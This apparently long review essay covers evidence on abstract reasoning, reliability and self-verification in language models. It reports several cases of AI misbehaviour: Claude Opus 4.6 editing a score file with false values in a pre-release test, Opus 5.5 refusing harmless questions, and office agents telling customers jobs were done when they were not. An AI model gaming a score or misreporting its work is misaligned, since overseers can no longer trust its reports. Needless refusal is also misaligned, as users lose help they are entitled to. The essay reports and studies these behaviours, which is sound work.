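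The researchers tested the idea on small networks that they trained from scratch. Each problem had three tokens. The first two determined a hidden intermediate value, which combined with the third to determine the answer. The researchers filled in the rules at random so that the networks could not exploit any other regularity. The networks learned to answer questions within coverage faster when more swaps supported them. On questions outside coverage, accuracy stayed at chance, about 1 in 50, however long training lasted, because nobody can infer a missing entry in a random table. The experiment shows where pattern matching has to fail, but it does not show that language models have no other method.

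Substitution also needs a lot of data. Chang and colleagues proved that a pattern matcher working with n different tokens needs roughly n^(2.5 − 0.5/k) training examples to handle every new combination of known parts. If k is 2, the exponent is 2.25, and the networks' measured exponent was 2.26. Doubling the number of tokens therefore multiplies the data required by almost five. The exponent was the same for networks with 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Teaching the networks to write down intermediate values did lower it, from 2.58 to 1.76 on a task with three steps, because each step became a short problem of its own.

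Substitution fails on some questions even with plenty of data, such as "How far is Dallas from the capital of its state?" Houston can't replace Dallas here, although both are in Texas, because the city determines the starting point as well as the state. On tasks of this form, the networks developed separate internal representations for cases that should have shared one. They reached 96% only after 36,000 passes through data that included nearly every possible combination. Writing down the intermediate value helped but didn't solve the problem. Chang and colleagues suggest that this difficulty may contribute to language models' trouble with planning, where one fact often affects the result in several ways.

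On the simpler task, the successful networks gave nearly the same vector to any two interchangeable fragments. A pure pattern matcher can therefore develop something like a concept of Texas, so finding Texas features in Claude doesn't settle whether Claude does more than match patterns. Chang and colleagues describe two abilities that would go beyond pattern matching. A learner could use a general property, such as the fact that order doesn't matter in addition, or apply an operation learned in one position to another. Claude's use of the same addition feature in sums and citations may be an example of the second ability, but its training text contained many citations, so it may have learned the citation use separately.

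### Structure that carries over to new content

A stronger sign of abstraction would be a representation that keeps a word separate from its role in the sentence. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words, so a model that just added up the words' vectors could not tell them apart. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether models solve this by pairing each word with a role such as subject or object. They give each word a vector f and each role a vector r, and encode the sentence as

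W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, while W and b only stretch, rotate and shift the result. In the simplest case, let A be 1 and C be 3, and the roles "first" and "second" be (1, 0) and (0, 1). The pair CA becomes (3, 1) and AC becomes (1, 3), so the result still shows which came first.

McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to the internal vectors of seven language models, then substituted its output for the real vectors, and the models behaved much as before. When the researchers edited a role, moving "clever" from the subject to the object in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as though the lawyer were the clever one, as predicted. The formula even worked for sentences with "scientist" as the subject when the researchers had fitted it only to sentences where the word had other roles.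 This is good evidence that the models represent structure separately from content, though it doesn't show that they use the structure to draw correct conclusions.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) comes closer to showing such use. The researchers found a small set of internal patterns in newer Claude models, each of which makes the model more likely to say a particular word later. When they asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the pattern for "spider" became active, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing that pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed the answers to questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency to the correct ones for China. If the model had stored a separate copy of the country for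 each kind of question, a single edit would not have changed all four answers.

These patterns make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed the most active ones throughout a text, multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero, but the model still wrote fluently and did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions. A good score on a multiple-choice exam may therefore be weak evidence that a model uses these patterns. In the commentaries that Anthropic invited from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

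### Signs of judgment inside a model

Lindsey and colleagues also studied what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. The model answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but replied that it could find no record of Michael Batkin when asked the same about him. Features that lead to "I can't answer" are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. Artificially activating the familiar-name features made the model give Batkin a sport, such as chess.

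The same error happens without interference. The researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Its familiar-name features were weakly active. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined when they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of their co-authors.

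This mechanism responds to whether a name is familiar, not whether the model knows the requested fact. The two usually go together, so familiarity is a good shortcut, but it fails on a famous person whose work the model knows only vaguely. It can't be the whole mechanism, because activating the features for unfamiliar names did not stop the model from answering about Jordan. Most of the disturbances also had to be far stronger than the model's normal activity. The opposite error also occurs. An experiment on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread found that asking a model to play a child increased its "I don't know" activity on a question it could normally answer.

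Other experiments have found that models assess correctness without saying so. Anthropic reports that when Claude reads code with a bug that nobody has pointed out, the word "ERROR" appears among its internal patterns. Post-training seems to strengthen such reactions. In one example, a user mentions taking a dose of medication without realising it is dangerous. "WARNING" becomes active in the finished model while it reads the message, but in the version without post-training this happens only when the model starts to reply.

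A model can also make such an assessment and not act on it. In a test before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and the model edited the file that held the score. As it entered the false values, the internal pattern linked to the word "manipulation" was active. This looks like a failure to act on a correct assessment, though linking a pattern to a word provides weaker evidence than an experiment that changes the behaviour. This case also differs from one in which a model encodes the right answer to a factual question but gives a wrong one. To show the latter, researchers would have to read the right answer from the model's activity on many questions it gets wrong, and then show that strengthening this activity corrects the replies.

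### The same mistakes in people

Critics often treat sensitivity to irrelevant details as proof that a model isn't reasoning. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested whether such details affect people too. They gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenarios, each with a blank and two ways to fill it, so guessing would score 50%. People averaged 71%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 87% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 90%, while the most accurate of the 42 open-weight models in the main comparison, Gemma 4 31B, scored about the same as people.

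Small changes had large effects on the human answers. In each scenario below, Ali turns on the stove:

| Scenario | Expected answer | People who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Soup on the stove: does it get warmer or colder? | Warmer | 85% |
| Soup on the table: does it get warmer or colder? | Colder | 31% |
| The soup gets colder: was it on the table or the stove? | Table | 95% |
| Coffee on the table: does it get warmer or colder? | Colder | 79% |
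| Stew on the table: does it get warmer or colder? | Colder | Under 1% |

People know that a stove doesn't heat soup on a table, because nearly all of them can infer the soup's location from its cooling. But they fail to use this knowledge when they have to infer from the soup's location whether it cooled. Inattention doesn't fully explain the errors, since a second group of participants tended to repeat their mistakes when asked the same questions again, and some wrote justifications for them.

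The stew score is so far below chance that almost everyone must have understood the question in the same unintended way. Since a story rarely mentions a stove for no reason, readers may assume Ali is about to heat the stew. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge some ambiguity and asked only for the more likely answer. Even so, some of these "errors" may be sensible guesses about what the writer meant, much like a model's use of an irrelevant number in a school problem.

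Another set of scenarios was about directions. If Chicago is north of Ali and Ali turns around, Chicago is still north of Ali, and the same is true of a painting. People were right 64% of the time about distant places and 58% about nearby objects. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that a city brings to mind a map, while a painting brings to mind a room, where people seldom use compass directions. The difference is small and doesn't hold for every question. For example, 65% answered correctly when a box was to the north, compared with 50% when Milwaukee was.

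The model that best matched the human answers was Gemma 4 12B, which got only 61% right. Across 22 combinations of topic and question format, its preference for the right answer correlated with human accuracy at 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect match. To find out why, the researchers wrote six altered versions of each scenario. Three changed the content but not the right answer, for example by replacing the painting with a mountain. The other three changed the structure and therefore the answer, for example by replacing north with south. By swapping in activity from these versions, they estimated how much each attention head responded to content and to structure. (They sometimes call the heads "neurons".)

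They then found that switching off even a few content-sensitive heads sharply reduced the match with human answers. Switching off structure-sensitive heads reduced it less than switching off heads at random. These results held across 15 models, and switching off content-sensitive heads also reduced accuracy more. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that these models resemble people because they match patterns. However, content-sensitive heads tend to sit in earlier layers, so switching them off may also remove information that later layers would need for abstract reasoning.

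The strongest models, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1, matched people less closely because they avoided many human mistakes. Researchers outside OpenAI also can't examine GPT-5.2's attention heads. The comparison favoured quick reactions, because the researchers measured the open-weight models' preference between the two answers directly, without letting them write out intermediate steps.

### What the evidence says about abstract reasoning

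These experiments make it hard to claim that language models have no abstract reasoning. A model with only surface associations would not give four correct answers about China after a single internal edit. The networks that Chang and colleagues trained struggled to form general representations, but they were small and learned only from random tables.

More plausibly, models have some abstract reasoning and use it unevenly. Claude's shortcut from Dallas to Austin operated alongside the inference through Texas, and the models in the everyday scenarios had structure-sensitive heads that contributed little to their human-like answers. The weakness of this view is that one can explain any mistake by saying the model had the ability and didn't use it. Internal experiments offer a way to check. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish"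 with the one for "French". Claude switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the language, but it still continued the passage in Spanish, so it was using the pattern only for the first task.

Studdiford and Lupyan take the more radical view that pattern matching is how minds normally reason. Everyday problems depend heavily on their particular content, they argue, so abstract rules that ignore it often work poorly. They point out that people who can state the rule for even numbers still sometimes call 798 odd. But their evidence about people is entirely behavioural, and two systems can make the same mistakes for different reasons. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) raises the possibility that models learn such effects directly from the people who wrote their training text. If so, a model's resemblance to people may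 be better evidence about human writing than about how human brains work.

Studdiford and Lupyan accept that people can also stop, notice a mistake and work through a problem on paper. Their account is therefore most convincing for quick answers to everyday questions. They suspect that the strongest models, too, have learned better patterns rather than more abstract ones. DeepSeek-R1 would be a good model to test this on, because it wrote longer reasoning on the problems that people found harder and its parameters are public. Studdiford and Lupyan used it only as an online service, but researchers could switch off its attention heads to see which ones its 90% score depends on.

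## How often does a model fail at something it can do?

If models have some abstract reasoning but use it unevenly, they should sometimes fail at a problem they have already solved. An ordinary test score can't show this, because a model that scores 50% might always solve the same half of the problems, or it might have an even chance of solving each one. A tester has to run each problem repeatedly to tell these cases apart.

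### Two ways to score repeated attempts

Researchers measure success over repeated attempts with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, and pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that all k are. Tests of programming ability commonly use pass@k, since a programmer can generate ten programs and keep the one that works. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer-service agents, which are models that can look up and change records as well as write replies. A company can't put a customer through the same conversation ten times, so it needs an agent that succeeds consistently.

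If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. Since testers don't know p, they estimate both from n runs, of which c were correct:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. There are 15 ways to choose four runs out of six. If five of the six were correct, 5 of those 15 choices contain no failure, so pass^4 is 33%.

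| Correct runs out of six | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These estimates are very rough for a single problem. In an example from *AgentWorld* (2026), an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. The formula gives a pass^8 of 2.2%, which the paper treats as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8^8, or about 17%. The formula gives 17% on average over many sets of ten trials, but any one set gives 100%, 20%, 2.2% or 0%. Benchmarks get a usable figure by averaging over many problems.

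Neither measure isolates ability or consistency. A model that guesses at random among four options has a pass@4 of 68%, and pass^k falls whether a model fails a problem every time or only sometimes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency separately by averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the model's success rate on a task. The score is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails on each task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time on every task. The paper combines this score with other measures of reliability, such as calibration and robustness to rewording. Across 15 models tested on two benchmarks, reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

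### How Google built an exam of easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly tested models on questions that most people find easy. One question includes a picture of coffee mugs, and the model has to count the mugs at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. About 58% of the questions include an image, and the rest are text only.

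The Google researchers wanted questions that were easy to explain, required no expertise and would make a leading model's failure look absurd. They kept a question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four runs. They then wrote variants of each question that kept the task the same but could change the right answer, for example by renaming things, reordering clauses or changing the layout of a picture. At least one model had to fail each variant too.

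Four people answered each original question with only pen and paper or a plain text file, and were right 80.3% of the time. The researchers dropped every question that fewer than three of the four had solved, then removed families in which they found ambiguities or other flaws. This left 544 questions in 136 families of four. People had scored 90.8% on the remaining originals, usually taking about a minute per question. That figure is probably a little too high, because the researchers had selected the questions partly by whether these same people answered them correctly.

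Eighteen models then answered every question six times, without tools such as web search or a calculator. For each family, Kelly and colleagues multiplied the four pass^4 estimates to get the probability that a model would answer each of the four questions correctly four times, or 16 correct answers in a row.

### Sixteen correct answers in a row

The top five models in the table got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. On average, they had an 85.8% chance of getting all 16 attempts right.

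| Model | One attempt | Four attempts at one question | All 16 attempts in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 95.8 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 94.9 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 52.6 | 18.6 |

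Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one attempt and 29.4 points behind on 16 attempts. Excessive caution explains some of this gap. Opus refused to answer harmless questions in 1.6% of its runs, and without these refusals its score on 16 attempts would have been 67.4%.

Scores in the last column are lower because even a small error rate adds up over 16 attempts, but they are still higher than one might expect. If each of Gemini 4 Neon's attempts had an independent 96.8% chance of success, it would get all 16 right in about 59% of families (0.968^16). Its measured score was 85.8%, so its errors must cluster on certain questions. If Neon instead got each question either always right or always wrong, its 3.2% error rate would come from about 17 questions. If those were all in different families, it would pass 87% of families, which is close to its measured score.

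Errors cluster more within single questions than across the questions in a family. If errors were independent, Neon would get all four attempts at a question right 88% of the time, but it did so 95.6% of the time. If failures on the four questions in a family were independent, Neon would get the whole family right about 84% of the time (95.6% to the fourth power), only slightly below the measured 85.8%. Failing one question is therefore only a weak sign that a model will fail the others in the same family. Among the top 12 models, most families with any failure had failures on just one of the four questions.

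Models from different companies also tended to fail the same question. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 runs. The other three questions produced 11 failures in total. Kelly and colleagues checked that this variant was unambiguous and had the same logic as the others. But the human volunteers saw only the original questions, so it isn't clear whether people would also find the variant harder.

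Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these questions for lack of ability, because in nearly every family they get at least one of the 16 attempts right. This standard is lenient, since a model can meet it by solving one question in a family even if it never solves another. Averaged across the models, about half of the shortfall on 16 attempts comes from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs.

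A stricter approach is to compare pass@4 with pass^4 on the same question. The difference is 31 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 2.3 for Gemini 4 Neon and 0.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Astra, the best model, almost never gets a question right on one run and wrong on the next. It nearly always fails the same few questions, but it can usually solve close variants of them. These count as failures at something it can do only if the variants require the same ability.

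### What goes wrong, and when more reasoning helps

About 95% of the failed runs were wrong answers, and most of the others were refusals or responses that ran out of space. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 classify the causes of the wrong answers. It attributed 73% to visual perception, mainly misjudging a position or direction in a picture (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Many were close to correct, such as a count that was off by one. Claude was one of the models tested, but Gemini 4 Carbon assigned the same cause in 84% of cases.

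More reasoning effort helped far more with some types of question than others. These are the percentages for all 16 attempts at each model's low and highest tested settings:

| Type of question | Gemini 4 Carbon, low | Gemini 4 Carbon, high | GPT-6.2 Astra, low | GPT-6.2 Astra, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and following rules | 55.1 | 97.5 | 57.2 | 98.3 |
| Reasoning and language | 63.1 | 83.7 | 88.9 | 88.9 |
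| Space and position | 67.9 | 73.1 | 72.3 | 90.1 |
| Vision | 66.8 | 69.9 | 83.7 | 90.2 |

Averaged over all 18 models, extra effort added 28.5 points on questions with strict constraints, such as avoiding certain words, but only 1.9 points on counting objects in pictures. This is probably because writing out the steps helps a model keep track of letters or apply a rule, but if it has misread a picture, the extra steps start from the wrong facts. Even on text, more effort doesn't always help. Gemini 4 Neon scored about the same overall at low effort (86.8%) as at its highest setting.

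Two less common kinds of mistake are more relevant to pattern matching and judgment. In 8% of wrong answers, the model answered the familiar version of a question, such as by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition the researchers had changed, or by accepting a false premise. Altered-problem tests are designed to detect this same weakness, which appears here in models released in the second half of 2026.

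The other kind was a slip in a simple text procedure. There were 132 of these, 111 of them from the smallest models. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer. These are the clearest examples of a model failing at something it can do, because the correct result is in its own response and comparing the last two lines would have caught the mistake.

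### People find different questions hard

People and models made similar mistakes on the everyday scenarios about stoves and compass directions, but not on these questions. People did worst on mathematics and rule-following (76%), where models averaged 98%, and best on vision (84%), where models averaged 83%. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between the human and model accuracy rankings was −0.64, where −1 would be a complete reversal. Of these, people did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right.

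The human scores cover all 315 original questions, but the model scores cover only the 136 that remained, so the rankings are more comparable than the percentages. The way the researchers chose questions may also have exaggerated the reversal. Every question had to be one that some model got wrong. A simple picture of overlapping keys may be enough to cause a mistake, but a deduction puzzle probably has to be fairly convoluted, which would make it harder for people than a typical deduction puzzle.

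Some of the human mistakes resembled those language models make. One question asked about an event that never happened, and three of the four people named a real treaty. On another, three of the four added or left out a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence.

### Does the exam show that models are unreliable?

The researchers selected questions that some model had failed, so the scores don't estimate how often models get easy questions wrong in everyday use. The true rate is presumably lower. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the questions were finished, so the researchers couldn't have selected questions that those models had failed, but newer models may still share weaknesses with the older ones used for selection.

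The exam doesn't show that people are more reliable either. People missed about 9% of the final original questions, and GPT-6.2 Astra missed about 2% of the whole set. No person attempted 16 questions from one family. If human errors were independent, a person with a 90.8% success rate would have only a 21% chance of getting all 16 right, though human errors probably cluster too. On SimpleBench, a test of more than 200 text questions, including many trick questions, the claim that people outperform every model tested has been struck through. The human score of 83.7% came from only nine people.

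Most of the errors on the exam are errors of perception, such as miscounting overlapping keys, rather than errors of judgment. This is the biggest problem with using the exam as evidence about judgment. Without the visual errors, about 1,500 wrong answers remain in nearly 59,000 runs, or 2.6%, and the weaker models account for a disproportionate share of them. On text-only families, GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97% chance of getting all 16 attempts right. Inconsistency on short, easy text questions is therefore now a small problem in the best models.

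Judgment still matters when a model misperceives something but could have said it wasn't sure. Users who got a wrong answer usually got no warning with it. The responses expressed doubt or offered an alternative in 19% of failed cases by Claude's count, and in 13% by Gemini's. Anthropic's models did so more often than Google's or OpenAI's. Only 4% of wrong answers didn't commit to anything definite. Kelly and colleagues didn't measure hedging in correct answers, so these figures don't show whether models hedge more when they are wrong.

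### Longer tasks without pictures

Inconsistency remains a larger problem in longer tasks, even those without images. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave models 507 office tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or processing a refund. The model talked to a simulated customer and used software tools, and a program then checked whether the model had changed the right records and no others. Each model attempted each task 20 times.

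Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and solved 47.5% of tasks all 20 times. If it had been equally likely to fail on every task, the second figure would have been well under 1%, so it too had many tasks that it could do every time. The gap was much wider for Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, which succeeded in 57.4% of attempts but solved only 17.6% of tasks every time. The far smaller Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of tasks at least once but only 11% every time. Some of this variation may come from the simulated customer, whose replies can differ from run to run. On the retail tasks that Yao and colleagues used in 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% in a single attempt but only about 25% in all of eight attempts.

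Many of these failures do involve judgment. In 80% of its failed attempts, on average, a model didn't recover from an error message, an unsuccessful search or an unmet condition, and sometimes it carried on as though the step had worked. In another 10%, it changed a record incorrectly, in some cases while telling the customer that the job was done. When a tool returns an error, the model has the information it needs to notice the problem, unlike when it misreads a picture.

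Running a task again can expose some unnoticed mistakes, because the results will differ. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), agents passed 24 tasks at least once in repeated runs but passed only 12 of them every time, so rerunning would have given reason to doubt the results on the other 12. Rerunning is less useful when a model gets a question wrong every time, because it may repeat the same wrong answer. To catch that kind of mistake, a person, or possibly the model itself, has to check whether the answer is correct.

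## Can a model tell whether its own answer is correct?

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time could still be useful if it rejected that answer when checking it. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that companies and academics already use additional models to check a model's work and prompt it to try again. How much this helps depends on how good the checker is and how many of the answers were right to begin with.

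### The generation-verification gap

The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model produces correct answers and how well it recognises them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, give a formal definition for a model that checks its own answers. In simpler notation than theirs, let p be the share of its answers that are right, a the share of right answers it accepts, and b the share of wrong answers it accepts. The share of its verdicts that are correct is

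V = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b)

and the gap is V − p, which simplifies to

V − p = (1 − p)(1 − b) − p(1 − a)

The gap is therefore positive when the model rejects more wrong answers than right ones. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and sees 1,000 answers:

| | Easy questions (60% right) | Hard questions (10% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 540 of 600 | 90 of 100 |
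| Wrong answers accepted | 120 of 400 | 270 of 900 |
| Accepted answers that are right | 82% | 25% |
| Correct verdicts (V) | 82% | 72% |
| Gap (V − p) | 22 points | 62 points |

The checker is three times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, so its approval triples the odds that an answer is right. On the easy questions, the odds rise from 3:2 to 9:2. On the hard questions, they rise from 1:9 to only 1:3, so three out of four approved answers are wrong.

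The gap is still much larger on the hard questions because so many of the answers are wrong. A checker that rejected every answer would be right 90% of the time on those questions, compared with 72% for this checker. When the answers come from a user instead of the model, Davidson and colleagues correct for this imbalance by subtracting the score of a checker that always gives the more common verdict. By that measure, this checker scores 22 points on the easy questions and −18 on the hard ones.

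Checking again helps if the second check makes different mistakes. If the errors were independent, a second approval would triple the odds again, and half of the approved answers to the hard questions would be right. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which trains a model for olympiad mathematics, has the model check each of its proofs 64 times. It accepts a proof only if at least 60 of the checks return a usable score and all of those give full marks. If each check independently had a 90% chance of accepting a correct proof, fewer than one correct proof in 500 would pass. The rule can work only if the model accepts some correct proofs almost every time, and it cannot catch a flaw that the model misses every time.

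### Why checking should be easier, and when it isn't

Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but one multiplication confirms that they are 83 and 97. Most computer scientists believe that many problems are much harder to solve than to check, although nobody has proved it. Davidson and colleagues call this gap between solving and checking computational, and distinguish it from factual and aesthetic gaps. In a factual gap, someone who can't recall the capital of Australia may still recognise "Canberra". A model also has far fewer ways to go wrong when it answers yes or no than when it writes out a name. In an aesthetic gap, a reader can recognise great prose without being able to write it.

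This advantage can disappear. Nothing in the sentence "the capital of Australia is Canberra" shows that it is true, so a checker that has never learned the fact can't tell whether it is true. Long arguments are hard to check because a single bad step can invalidate them. If a checker wrongly objects to just 1% of sound steps, it will reject 63% of sound proofs with 100 steps. When a step relies on a published theorem, the checker also has to find the publication and confirm that it contains the theorem.

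A model checking an answer may also repeat the error that produced it. A model that adds up every number in a word problem, including the bus driver's age, will probably get the same total when it checks. Lu and colleagues (2025), cited in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found that self-verification helps less when the model checking an answer is similar to the one that wrote it. Using another company's model reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In tests of share prices by Davidson and colleagues, OpenAI's and Google's models were each right more than 90% of the time, but their errors coincided more than twice as often as expected by chance.

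### Asking a model to correct itself

Early attempts at self-correction told a model to review and revise its answer. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues found that without outside feedback, this method often failed to improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it. Some earlier successes had used the correct answers, which users don't have, to decide when the model should stop revising.

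Revising answers can lower a model's accuracy because the model may change right answers to wrong ones. If a model is right 80% of the time, and revising corrects 10% of its wrong answers but spoils 5% of its right ones, its accuracy drops to 78%.

After training with verifiable rewards, reasoning models later began to check their work unprompted, writing phrases such as "let me double-check". *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses suggesting that most of these checks are "fake verification", which looks like checking but has little effect on the final answer.

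### Training a model to check its answers

Chen and colleagues tested whether a model that learns to solve problems also learns to check solutions. They trained two copies of each of three small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on the same mathematics problems. They rewarded one copy for correct final answers. The other copy also wrote answers, but they rewarded it only for correctly judging whether an answer it had written was right. They gave it equal numbers of right and wrong answers to judge.

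They then tested the copies on six sets of math problems and had them judge another model's solutions. The accuracy figures are percentages.

| Model and training | Problems solved | Average tokens written | Solutions judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | | | 45.6 |
| 1.5B, trained to solve | 20.2 | 1,604 | 46.0 |
| 1.5B, trained to check | 21.7 | 1,227 | 62.3 |
| 3B, untrained | | | 59.8 |
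| 3B, trained to solve | 28.5 | 3,273 | 55.2 |
| 3B, trained to check | 29.5 | 1,936 | 65.7 |
| 7B, untrained | | | 64.5 |
| 7B, trained to solve | 38.9 | 4,458 | 68.8 |
| 7B, trained to check | 38.4 | 1,152 | 69.5 |

("Untrained" means without either kind of extra training, and B stands for billions of parameters.)

Models that learned to check solutions became about as good at solving problems as models that learned to solve them, and they wrote much less. Chen and colleagues also conclude that learning to solve doesn't improve checking, but this holds only for the two smaller models. The 7B model's checking score rose 4.4 points when it learned to solve, almost as much as the 5.0 points it gained from learning to check. Three model sizes are too few to tell whether the asymmetry disappears in larger models. A checking score of 69.5% also isn't necessarily good, because a model that approved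 every solution would score 70% if 70% of them were right.

Other tests suggest that the model trained to check its answers really was checking them. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partly finished solutions to 1,545 problems, then had the models continue from there. The model trained to check recovered far more often than the others. The researchers also had the 1.5B models write 32 answers to each problem and choose the most common one, with and without taking into account their own verdicts on those answers. On one test set, using the verdicts lowered accuracy by 2.2 points for the model trained to solve and made no difference for the one trained to check. On another, it raised the score of the model trained to check from 3.3% to 6.7%, only one more problem out of 30.

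Alternating between the two kinds of training worked best overall, raising the 7B model's average from 38.9% to 40.3%. This gain is small, and the experiment covered only mathematics and small models from 2024. But it shows that developers can train checking directly, and that rewarding correct answers doesn't reliably produce it.

This training still needs the correct answers to decide which verdicts to reward. Feng and colleagues tried to replace them with agreement among three small models from different companies. The models answered in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and the last answer served as the group's. The method then adjusted a model more when its own answer was a poor predictor of the group's. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 points on three sets of mathematics problems, and the generation-verification gap shrank by 26% to 40%. However, the method can't detect a mistake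 that all three models make.

### Recognising facts that a model can't recall

To find out when the gap appears for facts, Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, including one that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open-weight models on different wordings of these facts, then tested the models with questions ("What is the cure?") and with statements to accept or reject. Because the facts were new, the researchers knew exactly how often each model had seen them.

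All the models learned to recognise the facts before they could recall them. With more training, recall usually caught up, but in one small model it never did. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher score.

After training on sentences that changed a fact by naming a new cure, the models gave the new cure when asked, but they accepted the old one as correct too. None of the training sentences stated that the old cure was wrong. News articles often leave out this kind of information too. For example, an article about a new prime minister may not mention that the previous one has left office.

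Commercial models show a similar pattern. Davidson and colleagues tested models from the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families on share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For events with little coverage, the models could neither recall nor recognise the answer. With more coverage, they could recognise it but not reliably recall it, and with a lot of coverage they could do both.

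On basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 recalled the right score half the time. It accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Suppose two friends disagree about a score, one of them is right, and they ask the model about each claim separately. If its two verdicts are independent, the chances are:

| Verdicts | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
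| Accepts only the right score | 0.80 × 0.88 | 70.4% |
| Accepts only the wrong score | 0.20 × 0.12 | 2.4% |
| Accepts both | 0.80 × 0.12 | 9.6% |
| Rejects both | 0.20 × 0.88 | 17.6% |

When the model accepts exactly one of the scores, it is right about 97% of the time, so the friends should ask it to check their claims rather than ask it for the score.

The wrong scores in this test came from the researchers, so GPT 5.4 might not reject wrong scores of its own. A model's own mistakes are probably the ones it finds most plausible, and plausible mistakes are harder to reject. In a test on the American music charts, the models were less likely to reject a wrong song if it had held the same position a week earlier or later than if it was picked at random from the top ten.

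More reasoning effort barely changed recall or overall accuracy in checking statements. It made OpenAI's models more likely to accept statements, including wrong ones, but made Google's models less biased towards accepting them. GPT 5.4 Nano, the smallest OpenAI model in the study, refused to answer most questions about poorly covered events but still judged whether statements about the same events were true.

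### Models as graders

Expert graders are scarce, so researchers often have one model grade another's work. This can be much easier than checking one's own answer, because the grader may be given the solution. The grading prompts in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) include a correct solution and a marking scheme. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) has a model compare only the results with the published answers. The paper says this isn't a review of the proofs, so a correct result with a faulty proof could pass.

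Even experts need to agree on a standard before they can say whether a proof is correct. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) uses two standards. Under its olympiad rules, leaving out a nontrivial part of the argument is a serious flaw even if the strategy is clear. Under its rules for research mathematics, the same omission is minor if the solution states the missing claim and gives a sensible route to it, and nobody has found a reason the route fails. A grader could therefore be right to fail a proof under the olympiad rules and pass it under the research rules.

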